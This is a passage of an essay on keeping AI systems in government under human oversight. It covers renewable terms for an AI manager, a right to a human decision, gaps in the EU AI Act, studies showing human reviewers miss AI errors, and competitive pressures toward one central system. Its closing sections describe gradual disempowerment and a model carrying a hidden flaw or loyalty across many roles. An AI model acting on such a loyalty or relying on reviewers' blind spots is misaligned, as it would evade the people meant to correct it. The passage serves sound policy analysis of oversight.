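Laws can also limit an AI system's authority, for example by setting a fixed term like the five years suggested earlier for an AI manager. But renewal can become routine. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date of 2005. Congress later made most of them permanent and kept extending others until they lapsed in 2020. A time limit on an AI manager would be more useful if parliament had to see a tested replacement before voting on renewal.

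Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, propose a human right to a human decision in some matters that seriously affect people, such as a prison sentence or a refusal of benefits. The law could forbid AI from making these decisions, let people choose a human decision-maker from the start, or let them appeal to a human afterwards.

Ober and Tasioulas accept that AI could reduce long waits for justice, citing estimates of 30 million pending cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. But they think a litigant is owed the real reasons for a decision. Their example, Lex Machina, predicts the results of patent cases about as well as leading lawyers do, but it does so partly from the names of the judge and the parties, which are not reasons for either side to win.

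Ober and Tasioulas also argue that mercy from a human judge expresses fellow feeling that the same sentence from a machine could not. This would be true even if a future system could explain itself and answer for its decisions. Some defendants would still prefer a quick and accurate machine, which is a reason to let people choose where possible. Ober and Tasioulas don't claim to have settled which cases the right to a human decision should cover, and they accept that countries may differ.

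The right protects individuals but doesn't control general policy. Someone could win an appeal against a benefits decision while an AI manager went on setting the benefit rate for everyone.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits but doesn't mention setting tax rates or national budgets. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties, The National Law Review reported that month. They were due to begin in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

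### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

People often fail to notice when a system is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
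|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. He warned that a reviewer may make a faulty system look acceptable and then take the blame for its mistakes.

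However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania were more likely to overrule wrong risk scores than correct ones. The staff didn't know that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores, but they could compare the scores with information from the caller and from official records.

Reviewers therefore need independent facts, enough time and the authority to disagree. A government could test them by adding known errors to the cases they review and publishing how many they found. Even good reviewers would see only the cases that reached them. Suppose a system decides a million benefit claims and gets 3% wrong. If half of the 30,000 people affected appeal and reviewers correct 60% of those 15,000 decisions, 21,000 people are still left with the wrong result. The government would have to check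 a random sample of the cases that weren't appealed to estimate how many mistakes it was missing.

### Whether competition would bring back a single manager

All these arrangements take time or money, so a rival that skipped them might gain an advantage. A large AI intermediary could negotiate lower prices than a small one, which would attract more customers and make it even larger. A government that feared an attack might take powers back from its regions so that one system could respond faster. Kulveit and colleagues rely on pressures like these in their argument about gradual disempowerment.

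Speed matters much less in some decisions than in others. A cyberattack may need a response within seconds, but a country loses little by spending three months discussing a pension reform that will last for thirty years. A country could let an AI system act alone in defined emergencies and require a vote to extend those powers after a few days. Central control makes some mistakes larger, which is a disadvantage when countries compete over a long period. Switzerland and the United States have left many decisions to cantons and states and are still among the world's richest countries, though neither has had to compete with a country run by a capable AI manager.

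Governments can also change what competition rewards. They could break up a dominant intermediary or require it to let customers take their records to a rival. Countries that wanted to keep human control of their armed forces could agree to limits and inspect one another. These agreements would be hardest to maintain when cheating was difficult to detect and could bring a decisive advantage.

Power could also become concentrated without any change in the law. Suppose the same company's model traded in the betting markets, mediated the citizens' assemblies, advised every region and helped the human reviewers. One hidden flaw or loyalty in that model could affect all four activities at once. A government could require different suppliers for these jobs and test whether their systems made the same mistakes, but it would sometimes have to pay for systems worse than the market leader's.
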